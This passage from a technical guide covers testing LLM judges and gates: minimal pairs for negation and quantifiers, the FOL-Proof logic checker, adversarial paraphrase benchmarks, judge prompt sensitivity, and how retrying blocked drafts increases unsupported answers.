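|---|---|---|---|
| not | Patients with asthma should not take the drug | Patients with asthma should take the drug | Reverses the advice |
| never | Patients rarely have seizures on the drug | Patients never have seizures on the drug | Hides a rare side effect |
| unless | Stop the drug unless the fever falls | Stop the drug if the fever falls | Reverses the condition |
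| all | Some patients can drive after a dose | All patients can drive after a dose | Reassures people who should not drive |
| most | Some patients need no blood test | Most patients need no blood test | Turns a possible exception into the norm |
| at most | Take at most four tablets a day | Take at least four tablets a day | Turns a maximum into a minimum |
| only | Give the drug only to adults | Give only the drug to adults | Removes the ban on giving it to children |
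| may | Nurses may give a second dose | Nurses must give a second dose | Turns a permission into a duty |
| must | Patients need not stop the drug before surgery | Patients must not stop the drug before surgery | Turns a choice into a ban |

A judge that rejected every claim with unfamiliar wording would get all nine right, so the test also needs edits that preserve support. For example, "No patients should drive after a dose" entails "No elderly patients should drive after a dose", and "Not all patients recovered" means the same as "Some patients did not recover." A sensible scoring rule gives credit only if the judge accepts the supported version and rejects the altered one. A judge that accepts everything then scores 0%, and one that guesses scores 25%.

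Eight of the nine words allow an edit that weakens the source without contradicting it. If all patients need a blood test, some do (provided there are any patients), and if nurses must give a second dose, they may give it. A gate that requires only one-way entailment correctly accepts these weaker claims, but someone who reads that some patients need a blood test will probably conclude that others don't. The specification should state whether such claims pass. The builder can block them by adding quantifiers and duties to the list of details that an answer must keep.

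A test should report results separately for each word. A judge that is right on 98% of the pairs for eight of the words but only 40% for "unless" still averages about 92%. Fifty pairs per word are enough to expose a weakness of that size, but a judge that gets all 50 right could still have a true error rate of about 6%.

### FOL-Proof and the judges it was compared with

The largest test of this kind covers translations from English into formal logic, which software needs before it can enforce a written policy. Clark and Katz released FOL-Proof in November 2026 to check such translations without relying on a language model to judge them. FOL stands for first-order logic, a notation built from "for every x", "there is an x", "and", "or", "not" and "if".

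FOL-Proof receives an English sentence and a formula that a language model wrote for it. After checking that the formula is well formed, it parses the sentence with a large hand-written grammar of English. The grammar returns each possible structure and leaves the order of the quantifiers open. A second program lists the permitted orders, and fixed rules turn each one into a formula. For example, "Every student saw a teacher" produces two formulas. In one, each student saw a teacher, but possibly different teachers. In the other, every student saw the same teacher.

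The last step compares the model's formula, φ, with each derived formula, ψ. A solver called Z3 looks for a situation in which

¬(φ ↔ ψ)

is true, which means that one formula holds and the other does not. If no such situation can exist, the formulas are equivalent and FOL-Proof certifies the translation. It rejects a translation only if it has searched every reading it can handle and found a difference each time. If the search is incomplete, or the sentence contains something the rules do not cover, FOL-Proof abstains.

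Clark and Katz built their test by making single edits to correct formulas. They added or removed a "not", swapped "every" and "some", reversed an "if", deleted a condition, switched who did what to whom, or substituted a different name or property. For two public datasets of simple, puzzle-like statements, ProofWriter and PrOntoQA, they used a solver to confirm that each edit had changed the meaning. This gave 21,584 altered formulas for ProofWriter and 27,255 for PrOntoQA. They also built LongFaithCheck, with 1,000 correct and 1,000 altered translations of longer sentences that each involve seven to ten properties or relations.

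Three LLM judges received each sentence with its formula and answered "accept" or "reject". Another method translated the formula into English and back into logic, then checked whether the result was equivalent to the original. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of correct translations accepted, followed by the percentage of altered ones rejected.

| Method | ProofWriter | PrOntoQA | LongFaithCheck |
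|---|---|---|---|
| Best single judge (Qwen) | 80.1 / 97.8 | 94.6 / 98.4 | 98.8 / 49.9 |
| Majority vote of three judges | 99.4 / 61.1 | 97.1 / 64.9 | 99.9 / 26.8 |
| Translation to English and back | 90.3 / 22.0 | 94.2 / 16.0 | 0.9 / 98.8 |
| FOL-Proof | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |

The Qwen judge caught about 98% of the edits in short sentences and half of those in long ones. LongFaithCheck also used a different prompt, so length may not explain the whole drop. Voting made detection worse because it let two lenient judges outvote the strictest one.

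All three judges were small open models from 2024 (Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Phi-3.5-mini). Clark and Katz chose them because they are cheap to run, and aimed to compare methods of checking, so these figures don't measure how well a leading model would do in 2026. However, the results show that a judge can do very well on short sentences and still miss half of the errors in long ones, and it is easy to test any model for this weakness.

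The judges did even worse on mistakes the models had made themselves. The same three models translated the LongFaithCheck sentences, and only 23.1% of their 3,000 translations were correct. The Mistral judge accepted 97.8% of the correct translations and rejected 4.8% of the wrong ones. A gate built on it would raise the share of correct translations from 23.1% to about 23.6%. FOL-Proof's verdicts matched the reference on 99.7% of these translations.

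### What an exact check costs and what it misses

FOL-Proof's perfect scores apply only to sentences its rules cover. When Clark and Katz ran it on all 8,049 correct ProofWriter translations, it accepted 78% and abstained on the rest. They also wrote separate rules for each dataset, with help from a language model, and tried them on examples from that dataset. An organisation would have to do similar work for its own policies, which are much less regular than ProofWriter's sentences.

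Abstentions add up when a decision depends on many sentences. Clark and Katz used FOL-Proof to gate a program that answers questions by logical deduction. The program could answer only if the question and every premise had a certified translation. Its answers were all correct, and they covered 25.5% of ProofWriter's questions, 56.7% of PrOntoQA's and 70.2% of those in a third dataset, RuleTaker.

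Without the gate, using the first translation that would run, the program answered 76.5% of all ProofWriter questions correctly and about 13% wrongly. For every 100 questions, strict gating removed about 13 wrong answers and 51 right ones. It left about three questions in four unanswered, which may be acceptable for access rules, where a person can handle those questions, but would not be for most chatbots.

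The few false accepts, 10 among the LongFaithCheck translations and 42 on PrOntoQA, came from ambiguous sentences. In five of the LongFaithCheck cases, the sentence had the form "Some nurse checks every patient." In the reference formula, one nurse checks all the patients, but FOL-Proof certified a formula in which different nurses may check different patients. English speakers use the sentence both ways, so these five accepts are defensible.

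The other five are more worrying. They have the form "Some patients are not allergic to the drug", and FOL-Proof certified a formula meaning that no patients are allergic. The grammar permits this reading, but people rarely intend it. Clark and Katz note that counting all these cases as genuine ambiguity would raise accuracy to 100%. That would be too generous for a safety gate, because a formula that denies every allergy could do serious harm. This happens because FOL-Proof certifies any formula that matches at least one reading. A stricter version could abstain when a sentence has non-equivalent readings, but it would certify even fewer translations.

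FOL-Proof also cannot handle several of the words in the drug example. Its standard rules exclude "may" and "must", as well as quantifiers such as "most", which first-order logic cannot express. Its notation also has no equals sign, so it cannot express counts such as "at most four". A builder who uses it still needs another check for rules that contain these words.

FOL-Proof can report what went wrong in a translation, and Clark and Katz used this to try to repair 500 rejected translations, with up to three new attempts each. Telling the model only to try again fixed 4.8%. Naming the kind of mistake fixed 22.8%, and showing it the nearest acceptable formulas fixed 62.6%. The model could have copied one of those formulas, so the last result is weak evidence of its ability to correct itself.

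### When a wrong formula gives the right verdict

Some pipelines save effort by running a translation and checking whether the solver returns the expected verdict. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (Singh, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) shows why this can fail. Suppose a rule requires approval for payments above $100, but the translation requires it for payments below $100. If the solver checks whether the conditions can be met, it will return "yes" for both versions, since there are payments above $100 and payments below it.

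Singh and colleagues prove that a score based only on the solver's verdict cannot separate a correct formula from a wrong one when both have the same verdict. Both formulas get the same score, so every comparison is a tie and the AUROC is exactly 50%.

The researchers instead trained a language model with 27 billion parameters to judge the formulas. For the training labels, a solver tested whether each translation implied a reference formula and vice versa. Both directions matter because a formula with an added restriction still implies the original. The training data included 732 wrong formulas made by small edits, such as flipping a comparison, that left the verdict unchanged. On 950 translations written by models, of which 260 were wrong but returned the right verdict, the trained judge had an AUROC of 96.1%. It was still 95.5% after the researchers removed items whose problem text also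 appeared in the training data. On a separate selection of 488 translations, the trained judge scored 95.0%, compared with 57.8% for translating the formula back into English.

FOL-Proof avoids this problem because it compares formulas, not verdicts. But the question-answering program's perfect record is a count of right verdicts, so it does not prove that every translation was faithful. Singh and colleagues' labels depend on one reference formula per problem, so a translation of another legitimate reading counts as wrong.

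### How current models handle stated logic

Stronger models do much better than the small judges in Clark and Katz's study. In *Not What You Meant*, Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can follow a stated definition of "not". The definition matters when information is missing. If a file has no record of an approval, some systems treat the request as not approved, and others treat the question as open.

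The test uses rules that depend on each other's failure. For example, suppose the valve counts as faulty if the sensor is not, and the sensor counts as faulty if the valve is not. There are two consistent accounts, one with a faulty valve and one with a faulty sensor. Whether the valve is faulty then depends on the definition:

| How to read "not" | Is the valve faulty? |
|---|---|
| A claim holds if some consistent account makes it true | Yes |
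| A claim holds only if every consistent account makes it true | No |
| Claims caught in such a circle have no truth value | Undefined |
| "Not" means that a step-by-step search for proof has failed | The search never ends |

Bao and colleagues generated 120 sets of rules, used solvers to work out the right answers, and asked about each set under all four definitions. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol answered every question correctly. The older o4-mini scored 94.8%, and most of its errors were on questions where the right answer was "undefined". Three open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters scored between 31% and 74%, depending on the model and the definition. Each also changed its answer in more than half of cases when the same rules were reordered.

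The rules were artificial and of a fixed size, so a perfect score on them does not guarantee a perfect score on a long contract. But the result suggests that a strong judge can follow an instruction for treating missing information, so the prompt for a gate with such a judge should include one.

Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, wrote 350 logic questions in five versions each, with the answers "Yes", "No" and "Cannot be determined". All the models tested, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, handled a single "not" well, answering both a question and its negation correctly in 92% to 99% of cases. Stacked negations were harder. On questions such as whether it is not the case that it is not true that cats are mammals, GPT-5.4 got all five versions right only half the time.

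Letting GPT-5.4 reason at length before answering raised that figure from 50% to 94%. But on questions about quantifiers, the share of questions with all five versions right fell from 92% to 20%. The model answered "Cannot be determined" 119 times out of 250 and was wrong every time. In a gate, that answer corresponds to "neutral", so the extra reasoning would have caused many false rejects. Because more reasoning can help a judge on some questions and hurt it on others, the minimal pairs should run at the reasoning setting the gate will use.

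Words for degrees of certainty remain a weak point, at least when models answer at once. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, tested 29 models on "might", "probably" and "must", with step-by-step reasoning switched off where possible. If Savir is probably coming to a party, it follows that he might come, but not that he is certain to. The results for plainly worded questions show the same split between lenient and strict judges as on LLM-AggreFact:

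| Model | Valid inferences accepted | Invalid inferences rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 97.7% | 98.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 89.2% | 87.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.4% | 64.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 67.1% | 88.7% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted over a third of the invalid inferences, such as inferring "probably" from "might". A gate that uses it as the judge could let a chatbot turn "this treatment might help" into "this treatment will probably help".

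The wording of the question mattered even more. Across all models, accuracy was 67.7% for "Does it follow that…?" and 29.2% for "Does it not follow that…?" Part of this drop occurs because the negated question is ambiguous. People often ask "Is it not true that…?" when they expect the listener to agree, so "yes" can mean that the statement is true or that it isn't. Hasan and colleagues tested this by comparing "Is it incorrect that…?" and "Is it invalid to conclude that…?" with versions that used "not correct" and "not valid". Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly 78.5% of the time with the clear wording and 17.5% with the ambiguous wording.

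When negated questions were included, only nine of the 29 models scored above 50% both on questions whose answer was yes and on questions whose answer was no. The result reflects both failures of logic and confusion about the question. A gate can avoid the confusion by always asking whether the source supports the claim, never whether it fails to support it.

### Odd questions and moral advice

*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, October 2026) seems at first to contradict these good results on "not". The study tested eight models on ordinary questions and then on the same questions with a negation added, such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" When GPT-5.6 Luna had answered the original question correctly, it gave the same answer to the negated version 52% of the time. The figure was 40% for Claude Sonnet 5 and ranged from 37% to 71% for the six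 open models.

These percentages are weak evidence of how often a judge would misread "not" in a claim. Almost any city is a correct answer to the question about Spain, so people have no reason to ask it, and a model may assume that the user made a typing error. A judge, by contrast, compares a definite claim with a source. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated its answer in two fifths of Yoon and colleagues' cases, but it made no mistakes on Bao and colleagues' rules, where the meaning of "not" was explicit.

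The open models repeated an answer more often when they had been more confident in it. Yoon and colleagues' analysis of the models' internal workings suggests that this happens because negation weakens the original answer, but not always enough to change it when the model was confident. A judge used as a gate might likewise overlook "not" more often in statements about well-known facts, such as the side effects of a common drug. The set of minimal pairs should therefore include familiar claims as well as unfamiliar ones.

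Negation also affects the moral judgements that models express. In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, Elkins and Chun (2026) gave 16 models 14 dilemmas. In one, a repairman who cannot afford surgery for his daughter could easily rob a store. The model had to agree or disagree with either "He should rob the store" or "He should not rob the store", and disagreeing with the second counted as endorsing the robbery. Across all the dilemmas, four small open models endorsed the action 24% of the time with "should" and 77% with "should not". The rate rose from 25% to 34% for commercial models from the United States and fell from 37% to 21% for Chinese ones.

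The small models disagreed with about three quarters of the statements whichever way the researchers phrased them, which explains the jump from 24% to 77% more simply than a change of moral view would. A judge with the same bias would reject both a claim and its negation, so testing it on both would easily reveal the problem.

The agree-or-disagree measure also overstates how often models endorse an action. Two annotators read 198 of the responses and found that 39 of the 102 counted as endorsements (38%) were not endorsements. In 25 of those 39, the model's explanation opposed the action. The models had to give their verdict before their reasons, so some may have given one answer and then reasoned to the opposite one. Builders whose prompts ask for the verdict first should check how often the explanation contradicts it.

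*Syntactic Framing Fragility* (Elkins and Chun, 2026), a companion audit of 23 models and 39,975 decisions, reports that small open models were 2.2 times as sensitive to phrasing as commercial ones. Some endorsed an action 80% to 97% of the time when the statement was that the person should not do it. The audit scores endorsement the same way, so its figures are probably too high as well. It measures sensitivity as the largest gap between four phrasings, but two of those add a goal and a condition, so the whole gap cannot be attributed to "not".

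Elkins and Chun also tried to replace their annotators with an LLM judge, which had to label each response as supporting the action, opposing it, calling it permissible, expressing uncertainty or refusing to answer. GPT-4o-mini matched the human labels 81% of the time but never chose "uncertain" or "refusing". The newer GPT-5-mini used only the labels for support and opposition. A judge offered a third verdict may therefore never use it, or may use it far too often, as GPT-5.4 with extra reasoning did. The test set needs enough pairs on which abstention is the right verdict to detect either problem.

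## Testing with adversarial paraphrases

The minimal pairs in the last section change one word at a time, but a paraphrase judge also has to handle sentences that are rearranged or completely rewritten. "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York" contain the same words but mean different things, so a judge that relies on shared words will falsely accept them as paraphrases. The same judge will falsely reject "The shop shuts at noon" and "The store closes at 12 p.m.", which mean the same thing but share only "the" and "at".

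As with the minimal pairs, a test set needs both pairs the judge should accept and pairs it should reject, so that a judge cannot do well by giving the same verdict every time.

### Same words, different meaning

The best-known test with rearranged sentences is *PAWS*, by Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019). They noticed that a common training set for paraphrase judges, made of questions from Quora, rewards counting shared words. Only about 1,000 of its pairs have the same words in a different order, and 80% of those are paraphrases.

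To make harder pairs, the researchers used software that labelled the words and phrases in a sentence by type, such as "location" or "adjective", and swapped items of the same type. One swap turned "Can a bad person become good?" into "Can a good person become bad?" The software used a language model to discard unnatural results. Most swaps changed the meaning, so the researchers also translated sentences into German and back, which usually preserved it. Five people judged each pair, and the researchers kept only pairs on which at least four agreed. The full collection has 108,463 pairs.

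BERT trained on Quora questions scored 90.5% on ordinary Quora pairs but 33.5% on the PAWS pairs made from Quora. About 31% of those PAWS pairs are paraphrases, so BERT did little better than a judge that accepts everything. After Zhang and colleagues added about 12,000 PAWS pairs to the training data, BERT scored 85.0% on the PAWS pairs and still scored 90.5% on the ordinary ones.

The improvement carried over only partly to other text. On a 100-point measure of how well a judge ranks pairs, another network scored 46.0 on PAWS pairs from Wikipedia after training only on ordinary Quora questions. Adding PAWS pairs from Quora to the training data raised the score to 70.5, and adding PAWS pairs from Wikipedia instead raised it to 92.9.

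### Different words, same meaning

Nighojkar and Licato (2021), in *Improving Paraphrase Detection with the Adversarial Paraphrasing Task*, paid online workers to rewrite sentences so that the meaning stayed the same but the wording changed as much as possible. An NLI classifier checked whether the two sentences entailed each other. A second model, BLEURT, scored their similarity from about −2.2 to 1.1. The payment in dollars was

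m / (1 + e^(5b))²

where b is the BLEURT score and m is 1 if the classifier found entailment in both directions and 0 otherwise. A successful rewrite with a score of −1 paid 99 cents, one with a score of 0 paid 25 cents, and one with a score of 0.5 paid less than a cent.

The workers made 5,007 attempts, and 53% of them passed both checks. Nighojkar and Licato used all the attempts to test a paraphrase detector trained on pairs of tweets. Its F1 was 0.75, slightly below the 0.78 that a detector would get by accepting every pair. Its Matthews correlation, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector, was 0.22. Training on other workers' pairs raised the correlation on a held-out part of the data from 0.22 to 0.44, and adding machine-written pairs raised it to 0.53.

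These scores measure agreement with the NLI classifier, because no person labelled the pairs. The classifier accepted "Fracture a leg!" as a paraphrase of "Break a leg!" and rejected a rewrite that only added "Florida" after "Fort Lauderdale". A detector trained on the classifier's labels may score higher by repeating its mistakes.

BLEURT also made mistakes. One worker rewrote "Treatment successful." as "The treatment was succesful." (misspelling in the original). BLEURT gave this near-copy a score of −0.87, so it qualified for 97 cents. Workers could see the payment for each attempt and revise their wording before submitting, which gave them a reason to look for rewrites that the two models misjudged.

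A language model can now write adversarial paraphrase pairs. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) used GPT-4.1 to reword 400 chatbot replies with as little shared wording as possible. The researchers read 40 of the rewrites and found that 39 preserved the meaning. GPT-5 mini flagged only 9 of the 400 as possibly invalid. Because people checked only 40, the true share of bad rewrites could be as high as about 13%, so people should read every pair that goes into a test set.

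### Why one dataset cannot rank paraphrase judges

The benchmark paper *PARAPHRASUS* (Michail, Clematide and Opitz, 2024) compares Llama 3 8B with a much smaller classifier trained on PAWS. On PAWS-X, a version of PAWS in seven languages, Llama did only slightly better than chance, and the classifier easily beat it. But on ordinary sentence pairs, the classifier labeled many with clearly different meanings as paraphrases.

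They therefore combined ten datasets. Three contain both paraphrases and non-paraphrases. Five contain only non-paraphrases, such as neutral and contradictory pairs from SNLI, so every acceptance is a false accept. Two contain only paraphrases, so every rejection is a false reject. The table gives error rates for the small classifier and for Llama with three wordings of the question "Are the following sentences…?"

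| Judge | PAWS-X errors | False accepts, five datasets | False rejects, two datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small classifier trained on PAWS | 15.2% | 30.0% | 18.3% |
| Llama, "paraphrases" | 44.7% | 9.3% | 11.8% |
| Llama, "semantically equivalent" | 40.7% | 1.2% | 41.0% |
| Llama, "expressing the same content" | 38.1% | 1.6% | 36.4% |

A builder who looked only at PAWS-X would choose the small classifier, which wrongly accepts 30% of ordinary non-paraphrases, probably because almost all the non-paraphrases in its training data were near-copies. When Michail and colleagues replaced a quarter of these with random mismatches, false accepts fell only to 27%. Replacing three quarters raised false accepts to 69%, perhaps because the classifier could then reject most training pairs for being about different things.

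The wording of the question changed how strict Llama was. Asking about semantic equivalence instead of paraphrases cut false accepts from 9.3% to 1.2% but more than tripled false rejects. Michail and colleagues suggest choosing the wording to suit the use, which they call prompt calibration. This is useful when a model returns no probability, because there is then no threshold to adjust. But the size of the effect is unpredictable, so the builder has to measure both error rates again after each change of wording.

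The benchmark also includes 338 particularly hard pairs, which are all the pairs in one section of STS-B that people had rated 4 or higher for similarity. A semantics expert and a student labelled them independently, disagreed on 56, and settled most of those by discussion. They labelled only 109 as paraphrases. The judges' accuracy levelled off at around 60%, and the best score was 62%, lower than the 68% a judge would have scored by always answering "no".

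These are almost certainly the same 338 pairs that Pinneri and Louizos counted as equivalent when testing the paraphrase filter in their guard-model study. That filter accepted 301 STS-B pairs. If only 109 pairs in the whole set are paraphrases by the stricter labels, the filter's precision was at most 36%, compared with the 64% calculated from the ratings.

### Results for later models

Michail and colleagues tested only one language model, Llama 3 8B, and it failed on simple changes of grammar. With all three prompt wordings, it rejected "The disaster saddened the girl" as a paraphrase of "The girl was saddened by the disaster."

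Larger models do better on ordinary pairs. *Surprisal Minimisation over Goal-directed Alternatives Predicts Production Choice in Dialogue* (2026) evaluated two ways of judging whether model-written sentences matched a human original. On 400 human-labelled pairs, an NLI classifier was right 85% of the time and a prompted GPT-4 model 98%. The sentences were short and not designed to mislead a judge, so the 98% probably overstates how well the GPT-4 model would do on rearranged or heavily rewritten text.

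A language model can also produce a score with an adjustable threshold. Lemesle, Chevelu and colleagues (2025), in *Paraphrase Generation Evaluation Powered by an LLM*, calculate one from the probabilities the model assigns and report that it depends much less on shared words than the usual measures do. A builder considering such a score should still test it on both kinds of adversarial pair.

### When people checked the accepted rewrites

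Researchers often test a classifier by having a program swap words for near-synonyms until the classifier changes its label. A similarity filter is supposed to ensure that each rewrite keeps the original meaning. If it does, every changed label is the classifier's mistake. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) asked people whether two well-known programs preserved the meaning of reviews that a classifier had to label positive or negative.

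Ten people rated how strongly they agreed that each rewrite preserved the original meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The averages were 3.28 for TextFooler and 2.70 for the other program, both well below the 4 that Morris and colleagues required. In one case, TextFooler changed "always watchable yet hardly memorable" to "always watchable yet just memorable", and the classifier's label went from negative to positive, which is arguably the right label for the new wording.

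Raters' scores depend on the question they are asked. Morris and colleagues warn that people asked how "similar" two texts are will give high ratings to pairs that share most of their words, even when the meaning has changed.

They then tightened TextFooler's filter by raising the minimum similarity between a word and its replacement from 0.5 to 0.9, requiring a cosine similarity of at least 0.98 between the whole texts, and adding a grammar checker. They chose the similarity cut-offs by having people rate examples at several levels. The success rate below is the share of texts for which the program found an accepted rewrite that changed the label.

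| Data | Meaning preserved (1 to 5), before and after | Success rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 3.41, 4.06 | 85.0%, 13.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 3.05, 3.94 | 93.2%, 5.3% |
| Single sentences from film reviews | 3.37, 4.18 | 86.6%, 10.6% |
| SNLI | Not rated | 94.5%, 7.2% |
| MNLI | Not rated | 95.1%, 14.8% |

The limits on meaning caused nearly all of the fall in the success rate. For the single sentences, removing the grammar checker raised the rate only from 10.6% to 11.6%, while removing the limit on word similarity raised it to 52.9%.

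However, the lower figures may understate the classifier's weaknesses, because a cut-off of 0.98 also blocks many good paraphrases, including some that the classifier would have mislabelled. The true rate for rewrites that keep the original meaning probably lies between the two columns of results.

*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023), a later study with a different question, supports the main finding. It asked 378 people whether texts were positive or negative. They gave the expected label to 89% of the original texts and 72% of the rewritten ones. For five of the nine rewriting programs tested, readers gave a different label to more than a quarter of the rewrites, so many of the classifier's apparent mistakes matched readers' judgments.

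### Why a search finds the filter's errors

A filter can be right about most of the rewrites it accepts and still be wrong about most of those counted as classifier errors. Suppose a program produces 1,000 rewrites, half of which keep the original meaning. The filter accepts 90% of the good ones (450) and 5% of the bad ones (25), so its precision is about 95%. The classifier mislabels 2% of the accepted good rewrites (9). It also changes its label on 80% of the accepted bad ones (20), correctly, because their meaning has changed. If the test counts every label change as an error, 20 of the 29 errors it reports are actually correct classifications.

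The tester counts all 29 changed labels as mistakes by the classifier, but 20 of them are mistakes by the filter, which passed rewrites that changed the meaning. Searching for rewrites that change the label tends to find ones that change the meaning, because changing the meaning is the most reliable way to change a label. The filter causes a larger share of the apparent mistakes when the classifier is better.

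Paraphrase filters are less reliable when a program searches for rewrites that fool a classifier. The program keeps edits that move the classifier's score, and these often alter the meaning. It also keeps trying until a rewrite passes the filter, so even a rare filter error is likely to turn up among the attempts. The filter's precision on a random sample of rewrites is therefore a poor guide to its precision on the rewrites the program reports.

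Researchers can check a finished study by tightening the filter and seeing whether the result holds. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) tested whether models answer reworded questions consistently, using GPT-4.1-mini to confirm that the rewordings were equivalent. It then repeated the analysis with only the rewordings that GPT-5 also accepted, and found the same inconsistency. This makes it less likely that filter errors explain the result, although two models from one company may share some errors.

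### Rewording the judge's own instructions

The Llama results above show that a judge's error rates can depend on a single phrase in its prompt. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) studied this on a larger scale. Claude 3 Opus wrote four rewordings of each prompt for six families of judging task, and five models, including GPT-4o and Kimi-K2.5, ran the original and the rewordings. Across 12 datasets, this gave 825 combinations of task, dataset, model and wording.

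The table shows Fleiss' kappa across the five wordings, averaged over the models.

| What the judge decides | Answer | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the evidence supports an answer | 1 to 5 | 0.69 |
| Whether an answer is correct | 1 to 5 | 0.47 |
| Whether a text has the same content as a reference | 1 to 5 | 0.39 |
| Whether a reply is understandable | Yes or no | 0.31 |
| How good a reply is overall | 1 to 10 | 0.28 |

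Running the same prompt five times gave a kappa of 0.89, so most of the disagreement comes from the wording. The average kappa over all tasks is 0.40, although Subasic and colleagues also give 0.24 in their text. The task closest to an entailment gate, checking an answer against evidence, was the most stable, but the models differed widely: Kimi-K2.5 scored 0.90 and GPT-4o 0.55. The task closest to a paraphrase gate, comparing a text's content with a reference, was much less stable.

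Kappa can make a gate look less stable than it is. Fleiss' kappa counts scores of 4 and 5 as a full disagreement, but a gate that accepts both would release the text either way. Kappa can also be low when nearly every answer is "yes", because it discounts the agreement expected by chance, which is then high. This may be why the answer to the original wording matched the majority answer across the five versions 94.7% of the time on yes-or-no tasks, despite the low kappas.

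The result also depends on whether the rewordings ask for the same thing. Subasic and colleagues first checked this with a similarity score, which averaged 0.93 against a cut-off of 0.80. That is weak evidence that the meaning stayed the same, since Morris and colleagues needed 0.98 for texts that differed by a few words. In the new study, prompts with more similar embeddings also did not produce more consistent verdicts.

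The human checks are more convincing. Three annotators rated whether the prompts in each pair required the same task, and the average rating was 76 out of 100. Ten other people then judged 650 items using the reworded instructions, and their kappa was 0.80. The researchers say they rescaled the human figures to run from 0 to 1. If they did not rescale the models' figures in the same way, the gap between people and models is smaller than it looks.

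Some rewordings changed the task. One prompt asks whether a reply is "understandable", and its rewording asks whether it is "clear and easy to comprehend". A difficult but intelligible reply passes the first test and fails the second, so a judge that changes its verdict may be following its instructions correctly. A builder who edits a gate's prompt can easily change the task in this way without noticing.

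There is little evidence yet on how far the strongest current models share this weakness. Subasic and colleagues compared GPT-5.1 with GPT-4o and found that the two agreed well on factual tasks and poorly on summaries. These results do not show whether GPT-5.1 changes its verdict when the prompt changes.

Randomness in the model's output can matter as much as wording. When the researchers raised the temperature, which controls this randomness, from almost zero to 0.7, repeated runs of an identical prompt agreed with a kappa of only 0.39. A test of rewordings should therefore include repeated runs of the original prompt at the gate's settings. The builder can then count how many verdicts cross the threshold because of the new wording, separately for good and bad items.

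Combining the verdicts from several wordings helps mainly because it identifies doubtful items. On three datasets, Subasic and colleagues matched human ratings best when they kept only the items on which more than half of the wordings produced the same score. When they used the average score for the remaining items, the match was worse than with plain averaging on two of the three datasets. A gate that left out those items would be abstaining on them, and on tasks with numerical scores about 41% of items had no majority.

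## Generating candidates until one passes

When a gate blocks a draft, the software can have the generator produce more drafts until the judge accepts one. Users then see fewer refusals but more unsupported answers, even though neither the generator nor the judge has changed.

### The retry formula

Suppose a customer asks a question. The generator writes a good draft with probability p, and the judge accepts good drafts at rate τ and bad drafts at rate f. On each attempt, the gate releases a good draft with probability τp, releases a bad one with probability f(1 − p), and otherwise blocks the draft. The chance that it releases something is

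s = τp + f(1 − p)

To release a good draft on attempt k, the gate must first block k − 1 drafts, which has probability (1 − s)^(k−1), and then accept a good one. Adding up attempts 1 to N gives

τp × [1 + (1 − s) + (1 − s)² + … + (1 − s)^(N−1)]

The bracket is a geometric series that sums to (1 − (1 − s)^N) / s, so the chance of releasing a good draft within N attempts is

(τp / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

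The first factor, τp/s, is the gate's precision on this one question, given by the earlier formula. The second factor is the chance that the gate releases anything within N attempts, which approaches 1 as N grows. Since the first factor does not depend on N, no number of retries can raise the product above τp/s.

If the generator answers a question correctly only 5% of the time (p = 0.05) and the judge has τ = 0.9 and f = 0.1, then s is 0.14 and the ceiling is 0.045 / 0.14, or 32%. With one attempt, the pipeline releases a good answer 4.5% of the time and a bad one 9.5% of the time. Allowing up to ten attempts raises these rates to 25% and 53%.

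Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves this formula on the assumption that attempts at the same question are independent, with the same p, τ and f whatever happened on earlier attempts. A system that shows the generator the judge's objections breaks this assumption. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a pipeline that checks a flagged answer claim by claim, repairs it and judges it again. A repair raises p if the generator corrects the mistake, but raises f if the generator only rewords the mistake in a way the judge misses.

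The rates must also be specific to the question, because a judge may accept nearly every bad draft on one question and none on another. Iyengar examined eight LLM judges' verdicts on answers to MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. On average the judges accepted 93.1% of the right answers and 50.7% of the wrong ones, but a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight. If the generator keeps producing one of those answers, f for that problem is far above the average.

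### Why retries make the released answers worse

Retries lower overall precision even when precision on each question stays fixed, because they change which questions get an answer. Suppose a chatbot receives 1,000 questions, where p is 0.95 for 900 of them and 0.05 for the other 100. The judge again has τ = 0.9 and f = 0.1, and the gate retries every question whose draft it blocks.

| Attempt | Hard questions, as a share of those attempted | Good releases | Bad releases | Bad share of all releases so far |
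|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 774 | 14 | 1.8% |
| 2 | 41% | 112 | 9 | 2.5% |
| 3 | 81% | 18 | 7 | 3.2% |
| 4 | 96% | 5 | 6 | 3.8% |
| All later attempts | over 99% | 18 | 37 | 7.3% |

The first attempt settles 86% of the easy questions but only 14% of the hard ones, so hard questions soon make up most of those left. Precision is 99.4% on easy questions and 32% on hard ones, regardless of the number of attempts. The pipeline refuses most of the hard questions if it is limited to one attempt, but with unlimited attempts it eventually answers all of them, and about two thirds of those answers are bad.

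The second attempt is still useful. On easy questions, about two thirds of the blocked drafts are good ones that the judge wrongly rejected, and a retry usually recovers those questions. By the fourth attempt, hardly any of those questions are left to recover, and bad releases outnumber good ones.

A builder who knows only the generator's average success rate will miss this effect. The average p here is 0.86, for which the formula predicts that 1.8% of releases are bad at any number of attempts. Iyengar shows with real data how far such averages can mislead. Llama 3 8B has an average success rate of 27% on a set of 128 mathematics problems. If every problem were equally hard, it would solve 96% of them at least once in ten attempts. The measured success rates for individual problems imply only 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of them.

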